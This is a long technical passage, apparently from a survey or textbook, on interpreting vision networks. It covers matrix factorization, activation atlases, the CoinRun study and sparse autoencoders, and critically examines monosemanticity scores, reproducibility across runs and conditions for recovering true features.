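Researchers can use labels to find directions only for concepts that someone has already named. *Feature Visualization* describes combining units by hand. For example, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a picture of a black and white mosaic. But the article reports almost no understanding of how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist.

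One way to let the activations suggest directions is non-negative matrix factorization. Put the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row for each image position and one column for each unit. The method looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

$$A \approx SD.$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $D$ is a direction, called a factor, and $S$ records how much of each factor is present at each position. Because no entry of $D$ or $S$ can be negative, the method builds every activation vector by adding factors, and no factor can cancel another.

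If every cat produces the activations (2, 1, 0) in three units of a layer and every car produces (0, 1, 2), the middle unit is polysemantic. It responds equally to cats and cars, so its top images would mix the two. With $k = 2$, the factorization separates these two responses without any labels, finding one direction for cats, (2, 1, 0), and one for cars, (0, 1, 2).

### Activation atlases

Another approach is to visualize the combinations of activations that actually occur. In 2019 *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* did this for InceptionV1 in five steps:

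1. Pass one million ImageNet photographs through the network and record a layer's activation vector at one random position in each.
2. Use UMAP, a method that keeps similar vectors close together, to arrange the million vectors on a plane.
3. Divide the plane into a grid.
4. Average the vectors in each cell.
5. Make a picture of each average by feature visualization.

The usual objective for visualizing a direction $v$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$, where $h$ is the activation vector of the image being optimized. If $v = (1, 1)$, this product is 4 for both $h = (2, 2)$ and $h = (4, 0)$, so a picture meant to show two units together might show only one. For the last step, the researchers therefore multiplied the product by a power of the cosine similarity between $h$ and $v$. With a power of one, $h = (2, 2)$ still scores 4, but $h = (4, 0)$ scores about 2.8.

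In an atlas of layer 4c, animal heads gradually give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground and water. Sand and water appear separately in that layer, but by layer 5b a single cell combines them, which suits the class "sandbar". In another layer, the activations that support the class "fireboat" form separate groups for windows, cranes and water. Pictures of single units would not show which combinations the network commonly uses.

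However, an atlas does not break those combinations down, because each cell averages over a group of image patches. A cell showing sand and water could reflect one feature or two. Cell size also affects which patches are averaged together. The atlas can show only what occurs in the sampled photographs. The researchers also warn that a smooth path across the plane may not correspond to a smooth path in the original activation space.

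### A network that plays a game

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied matrix factorization to a network trained by trial and error to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws, and the game generates a new layout for each level. The network has five convolutional layers, and the researchers focused on the third, which has 32 channels.

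Feature visualization produced only featureless clouds of colour for every layer after the first. Hilton and colleagues changed the amount of random shifting, penalized extreme colours and tried other objectives, including directions found by factorization. They also retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, but none of these changes noticeably improved the pictures.

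Example images from the game revealed channels with a clear meaning, so polysemanticity alone did not explain the unreadable visualizations. The researchers think CoinRun requires little visual skill, so the network can recognize objects from small arrangements of pixels. This works well within the game but gives unpredictable results on other images. Optimization searches among all possible images, so it finds patterns that activate the unit but look nothing like the game. An unreadable visualization is therefore weak evidence that a unit lacks a readable feature.

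The researchers next factored the activations from a few thousand game images into 16 directions and looked at the patches that scored highest on each. They labelled one direction "coin" and others as the edges of platforms or boxes. Some labels still combined different things, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin direction also responded strongly to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, where the game displays the player's speed. The same direction apparently had different meanings at different positions, which could easily be missed in a list of top patches.

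Factoring the channels' contributions to the network's prediction of success usually gave more relevant directions than factoring their activations. With either method, most directions lay close to single channels. This suggests that many units in this layer were already reasonable candidates for features, but the factorization itself favors directions near single channels. It forbids negative entries, a constraint that is meaningful only relative to a particular set of axes and that excludes most rotated directions.

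Hilton and colleagues also tested whether the network used these directions by editing the next layer's weights so that it could no longer use the buzzsaw direction. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed, which shows that the network used the direction specifically to avoid buzzsaws. But the unedited network lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible. The edited network must therefore still have detected many buzzsaws in some other way, so even a well-chosen direction did not capture the whole feature.

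The researchers noticed that readable features appeared mainly at the level of objects, which is also the level the game randomizes. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features usually form at a given level of abstraction if the training data vary enough at that level, and usually do not form otherwise. With too little variety, a network can memorize its training examples without learning general features.

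To test this, they varied the number of training levels, training two networks at each setting, and two researchers rated eight directions from each network across many games. On average, the researchers judged 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. Success on new levels also rose, from about 63% to 99%. However, the ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The failed attempt with random graphics also suggests that variety may help only if the task requires the network to use it.

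### What the number of factors leaves undecided

Matrix factorization does not determine how many features a layer has, because the researcher chooses $k$. In the three-unit example, if cats and cars are equally common, $k = 1$ gives the single direction (1, 1, 1), which mixes them. With $k = 2$, cats and cars each get their own direction. With $k = 3$, one exact solution is the three original units, including the polysemantic one. Two and three factors both reconstruct the activations exactly, so reconstruction error alone doesn't show which description is right. A researcher could choose the smaller number here, but with real activations the error usually keeps shrinking as $k$ grows, with no clear place to stop.

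Hilton and colleagues used 16 factors in one display, eight in the rating study and four in another illustration. The 16 factors included separate ones for short and long walls but only one for "agent or enemy moving right". Adding factors does not necessarily split the features a person would want to separate first.

The method also cannot recover features in superposition. In the earlier example, four units each respond fully to one breed of dog, and a car activates all four at half strength. Four factors, one for each unit, reproduce every activation perfectly. The factorization would describe a car as a half-strength mix of the four breeds, and adding a fifth factor would not reduce the error. To find the car, a method needs to allow more directions than units and favor descriptions that use few of them at once, as sparse autoencoders do.

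## Directions learned by sparse autoencoders in vision models

In the layer with four dog units, a sparse autoencoder can find the car direction that matrix factorization misses. Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to language models and then, around 2024, to vision models.

### Encoding and decoding an activation

Training uses activations from one layer and leaves the vision network unchanged. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, start from a standard version that processes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries as follows:

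1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_d$, multiplies the result by a matrix $W_e$ and adds another offset $b_e$. This gives $m$ numbers.
2. The activation rule replaces negative numbers with zero, then keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. The result is the code $z$, and each of its entries is a latent.
3. The decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_j z_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and has length 1.
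4. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder matrix and the offsets to reduce the error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. An extra term revives latents that have stopped activating.

The ratio $m/d$ is the expansion factor. With an expansion factor of 8, a layer of 1,024 units gets 8,192 latents.

Older versions have no limit $k$. They add a penalty on the total size of the code, known as an L1 penalty:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

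In the dog example, one breed produces the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and a car produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the only latents are those for the four breeds, the code for a car has four entries of 0.5 and a penalty of $2\lambda$. Adding a fifth latent with the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) reduces the code to a single entry of 1 and halves the penalty to $\lambda$. Under the other rule, with $k = 1$, only the fifth latent can rebuild the car exactly.

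The encoder can also distinguish a car from a single dog. The car latent can compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 - 1)$, which is 1 for a car and 0 for one dog. The latent for the first breed can compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(2u_1 - 1)$, which is 1 for that breed and 0 for a car. Two dogs of different breeds would still activate the car latent, even with no car present.

The L1 penalty makes active latents too small. If a latent's correct value is 1, its loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. Jacquier and colleagues cite this shrinkage, and latents that stop activating, as reasons to drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents. But the researcher then has to choose $k$, and reconstruction gets worse if $k$ later differs from its value in training.

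Neither loss has a term for meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a sparse code with many nearly perpendicular directions need not match concepts that people recognize.

### Pictures of a latent

Researchers can visualize a latent the same way they visualize a unit, with example images or by optimization. The optimization can maximize either the latent's activation or the dot product of the layer's activation vector with the latent's direction $d_j$, and these two quantities can differ. In the example, the activation vector for one dog has a dot product of 0.5 with the car direction, although the car latent is 0.

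Work on vision transformers mostly uses photographs to show what a latent detects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* cites evidence that optimized pictures are less useful for these networks, and instead shows the patches where each latent is most active. In early layers, a latent may be active at a single patch, so the whole photograph reveals little. One first-layer latent in the study detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the patch grid.

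A latent can still have several facets. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a CLIP latent that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. All these facets relate to Brazil, so the latent, like CLIP's Trump unit, is multifaceted but not clearly polysemantic.

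### Curve detectors missing from the units

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 to look for the orientations missing among the ten curve detectors in layer 3b. The autoencoders were trained with an L1 penalty and had expansion factors from 2 in the first layer to 8 in the last two. Gorton took the training data from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, sampling positions with large activations more often because most positions produce only small ones.

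Gorton then tested the latents on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as researchers had previously done with the units. Some latents closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations between those of the known detectors, which had no dedicated unit. The paper plots some of these new detectors but does not give a total.

This is stronger evidence than a set of similar photographs, because the gaps were known beforehand and drawn curves test orientation directly. However, orientation varies continuously, so a sparse autoencoder with more latents might divide the same range more finely. The number of curve latents therefore need not equal the number of curve features in the network. Gorton also did not trace whether later layers use the new directions. Evidence of such use was part of the case for the original curve units.

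*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found curve latents in the second layer of a vision transformer too. Each responds to a particular angle, and together they cover the full range of angles.

Gorton's examples also show what can happen to units that are hard to read:

- Unit 44 of the second convolutional layer had defied classification. It contributes to latents for brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrast and complex striped patterns.
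- Unit 3b:376 responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. It separates into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both with the same orientation.
- Unit 3b:359, one of the double curve detectors, separates mainly into two latents for single curves and a third that still responds to both orientations.

Gorton suspected that the third latent for 3b:359 was a failure of the method, and so trained two more sparse autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the double-curve latent was weaker and the single-curve latents were stronger. This fits the suspicion but also shows that the decomposition depends on a penalty the researcher chooses.

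InceptionV1 splits these layers into parallel branches with different window sizes, and Gorton trained on only one branch of layer 3b. In a later experiment on the whole layer, even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight on that branch, and many were spread more widely. The curve results still hold because curve detectors were among the most concentrated latents, but training on one branch can miss features that several branches share. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and presents examples without measuring how typical they are.

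### The MonoSemanticity score

For a systematic comparison, Pach and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a label-free score that measures how similar the images that activate a unit or latent are. They trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer version of CLIP, using the vector that summarizes the whole image after each of four layers and at the final output. Expansion factors ranged from 1 to 64, and about 20 latents were active per image on average.

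Let $a_n$ be the activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest value in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate image model, usually DINOv2, converts every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. The published formula for $N$ images is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m s_{nm}.$$

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by putting 1,000 questions to 71 online workers, with three people answering each question. Each question showed two sets of 16 images, one set for each of two units or latents, chosen because they activated it most strongly. Workers were asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

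Agreement was about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. For the widest gaps, it was 93.5% in the main text and 100% in the appendix. The study therefore supports the score as a measure of how alike the top images look. It doesn't test weaker responses, so a second facet outside the top 16 images would not have affected the answers.

In every layer, the best raw unit scored 0.01, while the best latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The best latent in each layer scored at least 0.57 even with an expansion factor of 1, which gives as many latents as units.

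### Why the raw units score 0.01

The published formula cannot have produced these numbers. Suppose a latent is fully active on 50 identical images in a collection of 50,000 and inactive on the rest. Dividing by the number of all image pairs gives a score of about one in a million. A score of 1.00 would require all 50,000 images to be identical and to fully activate the latent.

Pach and colleagues also describe the score in words, as an average of similarities weighted by the activations. That suggests dividing by the total weight:

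$$\frac{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m}$$

With this version, the latent in the example scores 1.

Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as published and got average scores between 0.0004 and 0.106. They compared these with scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the original study and noted that their own sparse autoencoders were trained on patches instead of whole images. The formula could account for much of the difference, because it gives lower scores to latents that are active less often. Their results follow that pattern, with sparser codes scoring lower for each of nine combinations of network and dataset. Their finding that the score does not correlate with other measures is therefore weak evidence about the version with the corrected denominator.

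Even the corrected version puts raw units at a disadvantage. The units in this study are coordinates of the residual stream or of the final output, and no activation function sets their low values to zero. As a result, most images have a moderate activation after rescaling.

In a hypothetical set of 100 images, ten show parrots. Any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.6, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A latent that is active only on parrots scores 0.6. A unit with an activation of 1 on every parrot and an average of 0.5 on the other images has the same ten strongest images, but it scores only about 0.018. This is because the parrots form only 90 of the 9,900 ordered pairs, and the other pairs still have substantial weight. The average similarity over all pairs is 0.005. The unit's low score mostly reflects its activity on the other images, regardless of what its strongest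 images show.

The raw units' scores seem to reflect mainly how similar two arbitrary photographs are according to the model used to compare them. With DINOv2 as that model, the mean score was 0.0135 in every layer tested, with almost no variation between units. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the mean for the same units rose to about 0.48. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average similarity between images directly and found 0.52 for a CLIP model and 0.07 for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

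A fairer comparison would count a unit as active only on its strongest images, and on the same number of images as a typical latent. Pach and colleagues don't report such a test. Their raters saw the top images of some raw units, and the score usually agreed with the raters' choices, so the latents are probably more coherent. But the gap between 0.01 and 1.00 greatly exaggerates the difference.

### Highest and average scores

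Comparing the highest scores exaggerates the difference further. With an expansion factor of 64, an autoencoder trained on a layer of 1,024 coordinates has 65,536 latents, and only one of them needs a high score to raise the maximum. A latent active on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

The averages are much lower. The ranges below cover both types of sparse autoencoder in the study, at all expansion factors, with DINOv2 used for scoring.

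| Layer of CLIP | Highest latent score | Average latent score | Average raw unit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.61–1.00 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.0135 |
| 17 | 0.65–1.00 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.0135 |
| 22 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.0135 |
| 23 | 0.72–1.00 | 0.12–0.22 | 0.0135 |
| Final output | 0.57–1.00 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.0135 |

In layer 22, raising the expansion factor from 16 to 64 lowered the average score from 0.21–0.23 to 0.17–0.18, although the highest score reached 1.00. The widest sparse autoencoders therefore contain more latents with excellent scores, but a random latent is less likely to be one of them.

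Scored with CLIP, the latents averaged between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with 0.48 for raw units. The gap looks small because most photographs are fairly similar under CLIP. The best layer average covers about 29% of the distance from the raw average to a perfect score of 1 with CLIP, and 22% with DINOv2. The typical latent is therefore still much closer to the raw units than to a perfect score.

Sparser codes gave cleaner latents but a less complete description of the layer. At the final output, the average score was 0.37 with one active latent per image and 0.07 with 50. However, one latent reproduced 31% of the variation in the activations, while 50 reproduced 75%.

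A moderately high score doesn't guarantee that a latent represents a single feature either. Filus and Pokuciński show a DINOv3 latent that scored about 0.3 even though the images that activate it most strongly mix animals, textures, boats and food. They propose counting two images as similar if they activate many of the same latents, which removes the need for an outside measure of similarity. The mixed latent scored only 0.05 on this measure. However, the measure depends on the sparse autoencoder being tested to determine which images are alike.

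Class labels provide another check. Jacquier and colleagues found that when 32 latents were active per image, an average of only 22% of the photographs that activated a CLIP latent belonged to its most common ImageNet class. Weighting the photographs by activation raised this to 29%, so strong responses were more consistent than weak ones. Low figures do not show that the latents are polysemantic, because ImageNet's classes are so narrow that a latent responding to all dogs and nothing else would cover about a hundred of them.

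### How much sparsity explains

The images that activate a latent can be very consistent even when its direction does not align with a single feature. In the earlier example, one unit responded to cats and another to cars, and the direction that weighted them by 0.8 and 0.6 reached 2.4 for cats and 1.8 for cars. Subtracting 1.8 and applying a ReLU removes the cars, so the latent is active only on cats although its direction still includes both units. This latent would look monosemantic and could score as high as a true cat latent, but it would be inactive on 750 of the 1,000 cats.

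Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on vectors that describe small areas of satellite imagery. In one of the two datasets, a typical coordinate of the original vectors was aligned with 12 of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, but 88% of the autoencoder's latents were aligned with at most one group, and most of those with none.

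They then fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained only the encoder. These latents aligned with similarly few concepts, so the apparent selectivity came from sparsity. Learning the directions mainly improved reconstruction, reducing the unexplained variation to an eighth. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in language models, where baselines with random directions or activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

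The same problem affects the MonoSemanticity score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained sparse autoencoders for CLIP with an untrained one and with random activations. The average score differed little among them, both on photographs of birds and on everyday scenes. Pach and colleagues designed the score for individual latents, not for averaging over all of them, but most comparisons between sparse autoencoders use the average.

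Klotz and colleagues used concepts that people had already labelled, such as a spotted breast on a bird. For each label, they looked for the latent, or group of up to three latents, whose activity matched it best. This method penalizes both false alarms and missed images, so a latent that missed most cats would score poorly as a match for "cat". They also used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one. The latents matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off.

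Trained sparse autoencoders clearly outperformed the baselines on both tests, and the baselines scored close to zero on the edited images. Training therefore finds directions that correspond to concepts people recognize, even though the MonoSemanticity score barely reflects this. The matches were still weaker than those of classifiers trained directly on CLIP's vectors with the labels. Adding latents did not always help. In one type of sparse autoencoder trained on the bird photographs, matches kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply.

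### Units and latents under the same conditions

The fairest direct comparison of units and latents is in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, where raters didn't know which was which. The researchers drew 640 sets of example images per layer from units and latents, and rated each set as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no background in the field also rated the sets. Both the researchers and the students rated latents as more interpretable in every layer.

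Sparsity explains this result less easily than it explains the MonoSemanticity score, because setting a unit's weak activations to zero would not change its top example images. Learned directions evidently give more coherent examples than the units they replace.

The ratings were highest in early and late layers. In the middle layers, some latents seemed to represent things that are hard to name, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. The researchers also annotated about 6,600 latents from a supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. Their categories included "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", so they did not assume that every latent represents one readable feature.

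They also compared how well small sets of units and latents account for a network's classifications. They kept the most important ones in each layer, set the others to their median values and measured how much of the evidence for the class remained. Averaged over sets of different sizes, latents preserved 94% of the evidence in the supervised transformer, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, while raw units preserved 61%, 43% and 32%. Latents therefore give a more compact account of what the network does with an image. The result is weaker evidence that latents are monosemantic, because an image activates only a few latents but almost every raw unit. A small set of latents would therefore describe the image more completely whatever each latent meant.

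Pach and colleagues tested how single latents affect LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's vectors. They set one latent to a high value and asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word. Setting the latent high raised the average similarity between the answer and the images that activate the latent most strongly from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, the similarity was 0.28 between photographs and their correct class names, and 0.19 for random pairs. The latents' example images therefore predicted their effects fairly well, but the researchers did not run the same test on raw units.

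All of these transformer comparisons appear to use coordinates of the residual stream or of a model's output as the units, and those were unlikely to be readable anyway. Comparing latents with the hidden units of the feed-forward layers or the channels of CLIP's ResNet versions would be a harder test. Gorton compared latents with units that follow a ReLU, but only through selected examples. Latents had no systematic advantage on the automated score of Zimmermann and colleagues.

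## Whether a learned direction can be read as one feature

Reading a latent's example images as showing one feature requires the same three assumptions as reading a unit's visualization. The latent must respond to one thing, its images must show what activates it, and the network must represent the feature along that direction rather than another combination of units. Sparse autoencoders seemed most promising for the third assumption because they learn their directions from the network's activations instead of using its individual units. But if the activations determine the directions, training the autoencoder again should produce the same ones.

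### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders saw the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Because latents have no fixed order, the researchers matched each latent in one autoencoder to a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

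Two runs of an autoencoder on Pythia shared only 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, an autoencoder with 131,000 latents shared 30% with its rerun. Adding more runs raised the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Latents found in both runs were easier to interpret on average, but many of those found in only one also had clear meanings. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. A coherent set of examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the same latent would appear in another run.

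In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in vision models. They trained each type of autoencoder four times, changing only the seed, and measured the average cosine similarity between directions after the best pairing. For DINOv2, autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest latents scored 0.54. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear in a rerun and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees.

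Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable in both studies, scoring 0.71 on DINOv2. This gives slight reason to think that Gorton's curve latents, which came from autoencoders of that type, are also stable. However, the L1 version reproduced 84% of the variation in DINOv2's activations, compared with 90% for the version that keeps only the $k$ largest latent values.

### Different directions in the same plane

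Two runs can have no directions in common and still represent the same part of activation space. Suppose one run learns three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any vector in the plane with at most two active latents. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the latents would count as shared.

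Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in language models. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than Paulo and Belrose had found, perhaps because these autoencoders had fewer latents and only the decoder directions had to match.

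The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. The researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Even so, removing the unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. As a group, they occupied a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable latents did, and much the same region appeared in other runs.

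Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether such a region could cause the instability by making artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that such a region can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all of them.

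Curve orientation is a plausible example in vision. If two training runs divided the continuous range of angles differently, a latent's pictures could accurately show the curves that activate it, but the boundary between that latent and its neighbours would depend on the training run as well as the network.

As a control, the same study trained an autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of its latents could still score well, but very few of the latents reappeared across training runs. Comparing runs therefore reveals a failure that may not show up in interpretability scores.

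### Larger dictionaries and compound latents

The number of latents also affects which directions an autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2, and two sizes for another language model, Gemma 2. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others increased it because they duplicated latents already there, and helped only when they replaced those latents.

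Some of the duplicates resembled several smaller latents at once. To examine this, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the first one's directions. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to show why a larger dictionary can combine features in one latent. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active. Suppose "blue" and "square" each contribute 1 along perpendicular directions. With separate latents, the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent along the diagonal needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$, although the combined latent adds no information.

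In the layer with four dog units, the same kind of saving led to a latent for cars, a real feature with no dedicated unit. The loss falls in both cases, so a lower loss does not show whether a latent is a feature or a common combination of features. In a vision model, a latent for red cars could have perfectly consistent example images even if the network represents "red" and "car" separately.

Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that latents in large ones are often not basic units. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

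### Directions built from real activations

Fel and colleagues propose making directions more reproducible by restricting where they can point. In an archetypal sparse autoencoder, every direction must be a weighted average of activation vectors that the network actually produced:

$$D = WA$$

Each row of $A$ is one activation vector, and each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Using every image patch would require far too many weights, so the researchers grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster averages, $C$, in place of $A$. They also allowed a small deviation, $\Lambda$, which gives the relaxed version $D = WC + \Lambda$.

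In the earlier three-unit example, every cat produced the activations (2, 1, 0) and every car produced (0, 1, 2). Their weighted averages all lie between these two points, as (1, 1, 1) does. The axis of the polysemantic middle unit, (0, 1, 0), is not one of these averages, so the strict version could not learn it.

On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the stability score from 0.54 to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Part of the gain may come from how the directions are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster averages instead of at a random vector, so runs that share averages would begin with the same directions.

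A stable method could still return the same wrong directions every time, so Fel and colleagues also tested the autoencoders on collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from a known set of 9 to 20. For each object, they looked for the latent whose activity best showed whether the object was present. With DINOv2, average accuracy was 81% for the ordinary autoencoder and 94% for the relaxed archetypal one. The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because in a set of 20 objects a latent that never activates is already right 80% of the time.

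The archetypal directions also aligned better with the directions classifiers use to recognize their classes. In a ResNet-50 with the largest dictionary tested, the average similarity was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary autoencoder. This is good evidence that the method finds more relevant directions, but a direction could still combine several features. If wheels always appeared with roads in the training images, every average that included wheels would include roads too.

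### Latents that respond to several concepts

A reproducible latent could still respond to unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (NeurIPS 2025) states, citing earlier work, that many learned features still encode multiple concepts. Its own results are mixed and come only from language models. For each unit or latent, a language model described five clusters of strongly activating text, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. Of the four groups tested, latents from Gemma 2 had the most similar descriptions, which suggests they were the most monosemantic.

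But those descriptions were not very accurate. The researchers generated new text to fit each description and checked how often it activated the latent more than random text did. Even text generated from the best of the five descriptions did so only 54% of the time on average, compared with 85% for units in GPT-2 XL. Five similar descriptions are weak evidence of a single concept if none of them predicts when the latent is active.

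*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives stronger evidence against treating latents as monosemantic by default. It measures each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input, in hundreds of autoencoders for language models. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active ones typically supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some autoencoders more than 30%. If 4,000 latents contributed equally, ten would supply 0.25%.

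The most dominant latents were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. They barely show up in an average that counts every latent equally or in a random sample of latents. In most of the autoencoders, dominance increased with sparsity. Zhang and Wang therefore ask whether sparsity separates features or mainly suppresses the minor latents and concentrates activation in a few.

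Their result may not carry over to vision, but researchers could easily check by weighting people's ratings of latents by dominance.

### Conditions for recovering the true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an autoencoder can recover the underlying features at all. In their model, a layer holds $x_p = W_p x$, where $x$ lists the true features and $W_p$ squeezes them into fewer dimensions. They prove that, for certain regular arrangements of the directions, one of the best possible encoders is simply the transpose of $W_p$. The recovered features are then

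$$x_m = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_p^{T} W_p\, x).$$

Suppose grass has its own dimension, while cat and car share another with opposite signs. In one image, the feature values are 0.5 for grass, 1.0 for cat and 0.8 for car. The layer then holds 0.5 for grass and $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$ in the shared dimension. The autoencoder returns 0.5 for grass, 0.2 for cat and 0 for car, so its strongest latent is the one for grass, the weakest feature in the image.

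If the image contains only a cat, the same encoder returns exactly the right values. More generally, Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as features become so rare that two are almost never present together. If the number of latents also equals the number of true features, the solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

The car is lost largely in the layer itself, before the autoencoder, because different pairs of values can produce the same shared value. For example, 0.2 could be 1.0 minus 0.8 or 0.3 minus 0.1. The theory also leaves out the encoder's offsets and assumes that features occur independently and never overlap positively. In a channel after a ReLU, such as unit 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, overlaps are often positive.

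The uniqueness result helps explain why runs disagree. If a layer met the theorem's conditions and training always reached the best solution, every run would find the same directions. A real layer may not meet those conditions, because photographs usually contain many features at once and nobody knows how many latents the layer needs. Paulo and Belrose point to another cause, that the loss has many local optima where training can stop.

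For less rare features, Cui and colleagues propose giving the more polysemantic dimensions less weight in the loss. This made latents more interpretable in their experiments.

### Why the most active patch need not be the cause

In a vision transformer, a latent can be most active on patches that don't show what it detects, because attention layers copy information between patches. Suppose an attention head copies information about pills along a new direction, and a latent detects that direction. A patch of bare floor gets 80% of its copied information from the patch that shows the pills. The pill patch gets only 30% from itself and the rest from a nearby face. The latent then has a value of 0.8 on the floor and 0.3 on the pills. Covering the pills would remove both values, but covering the floor would change little as long as the floor patch still attended to the pills.

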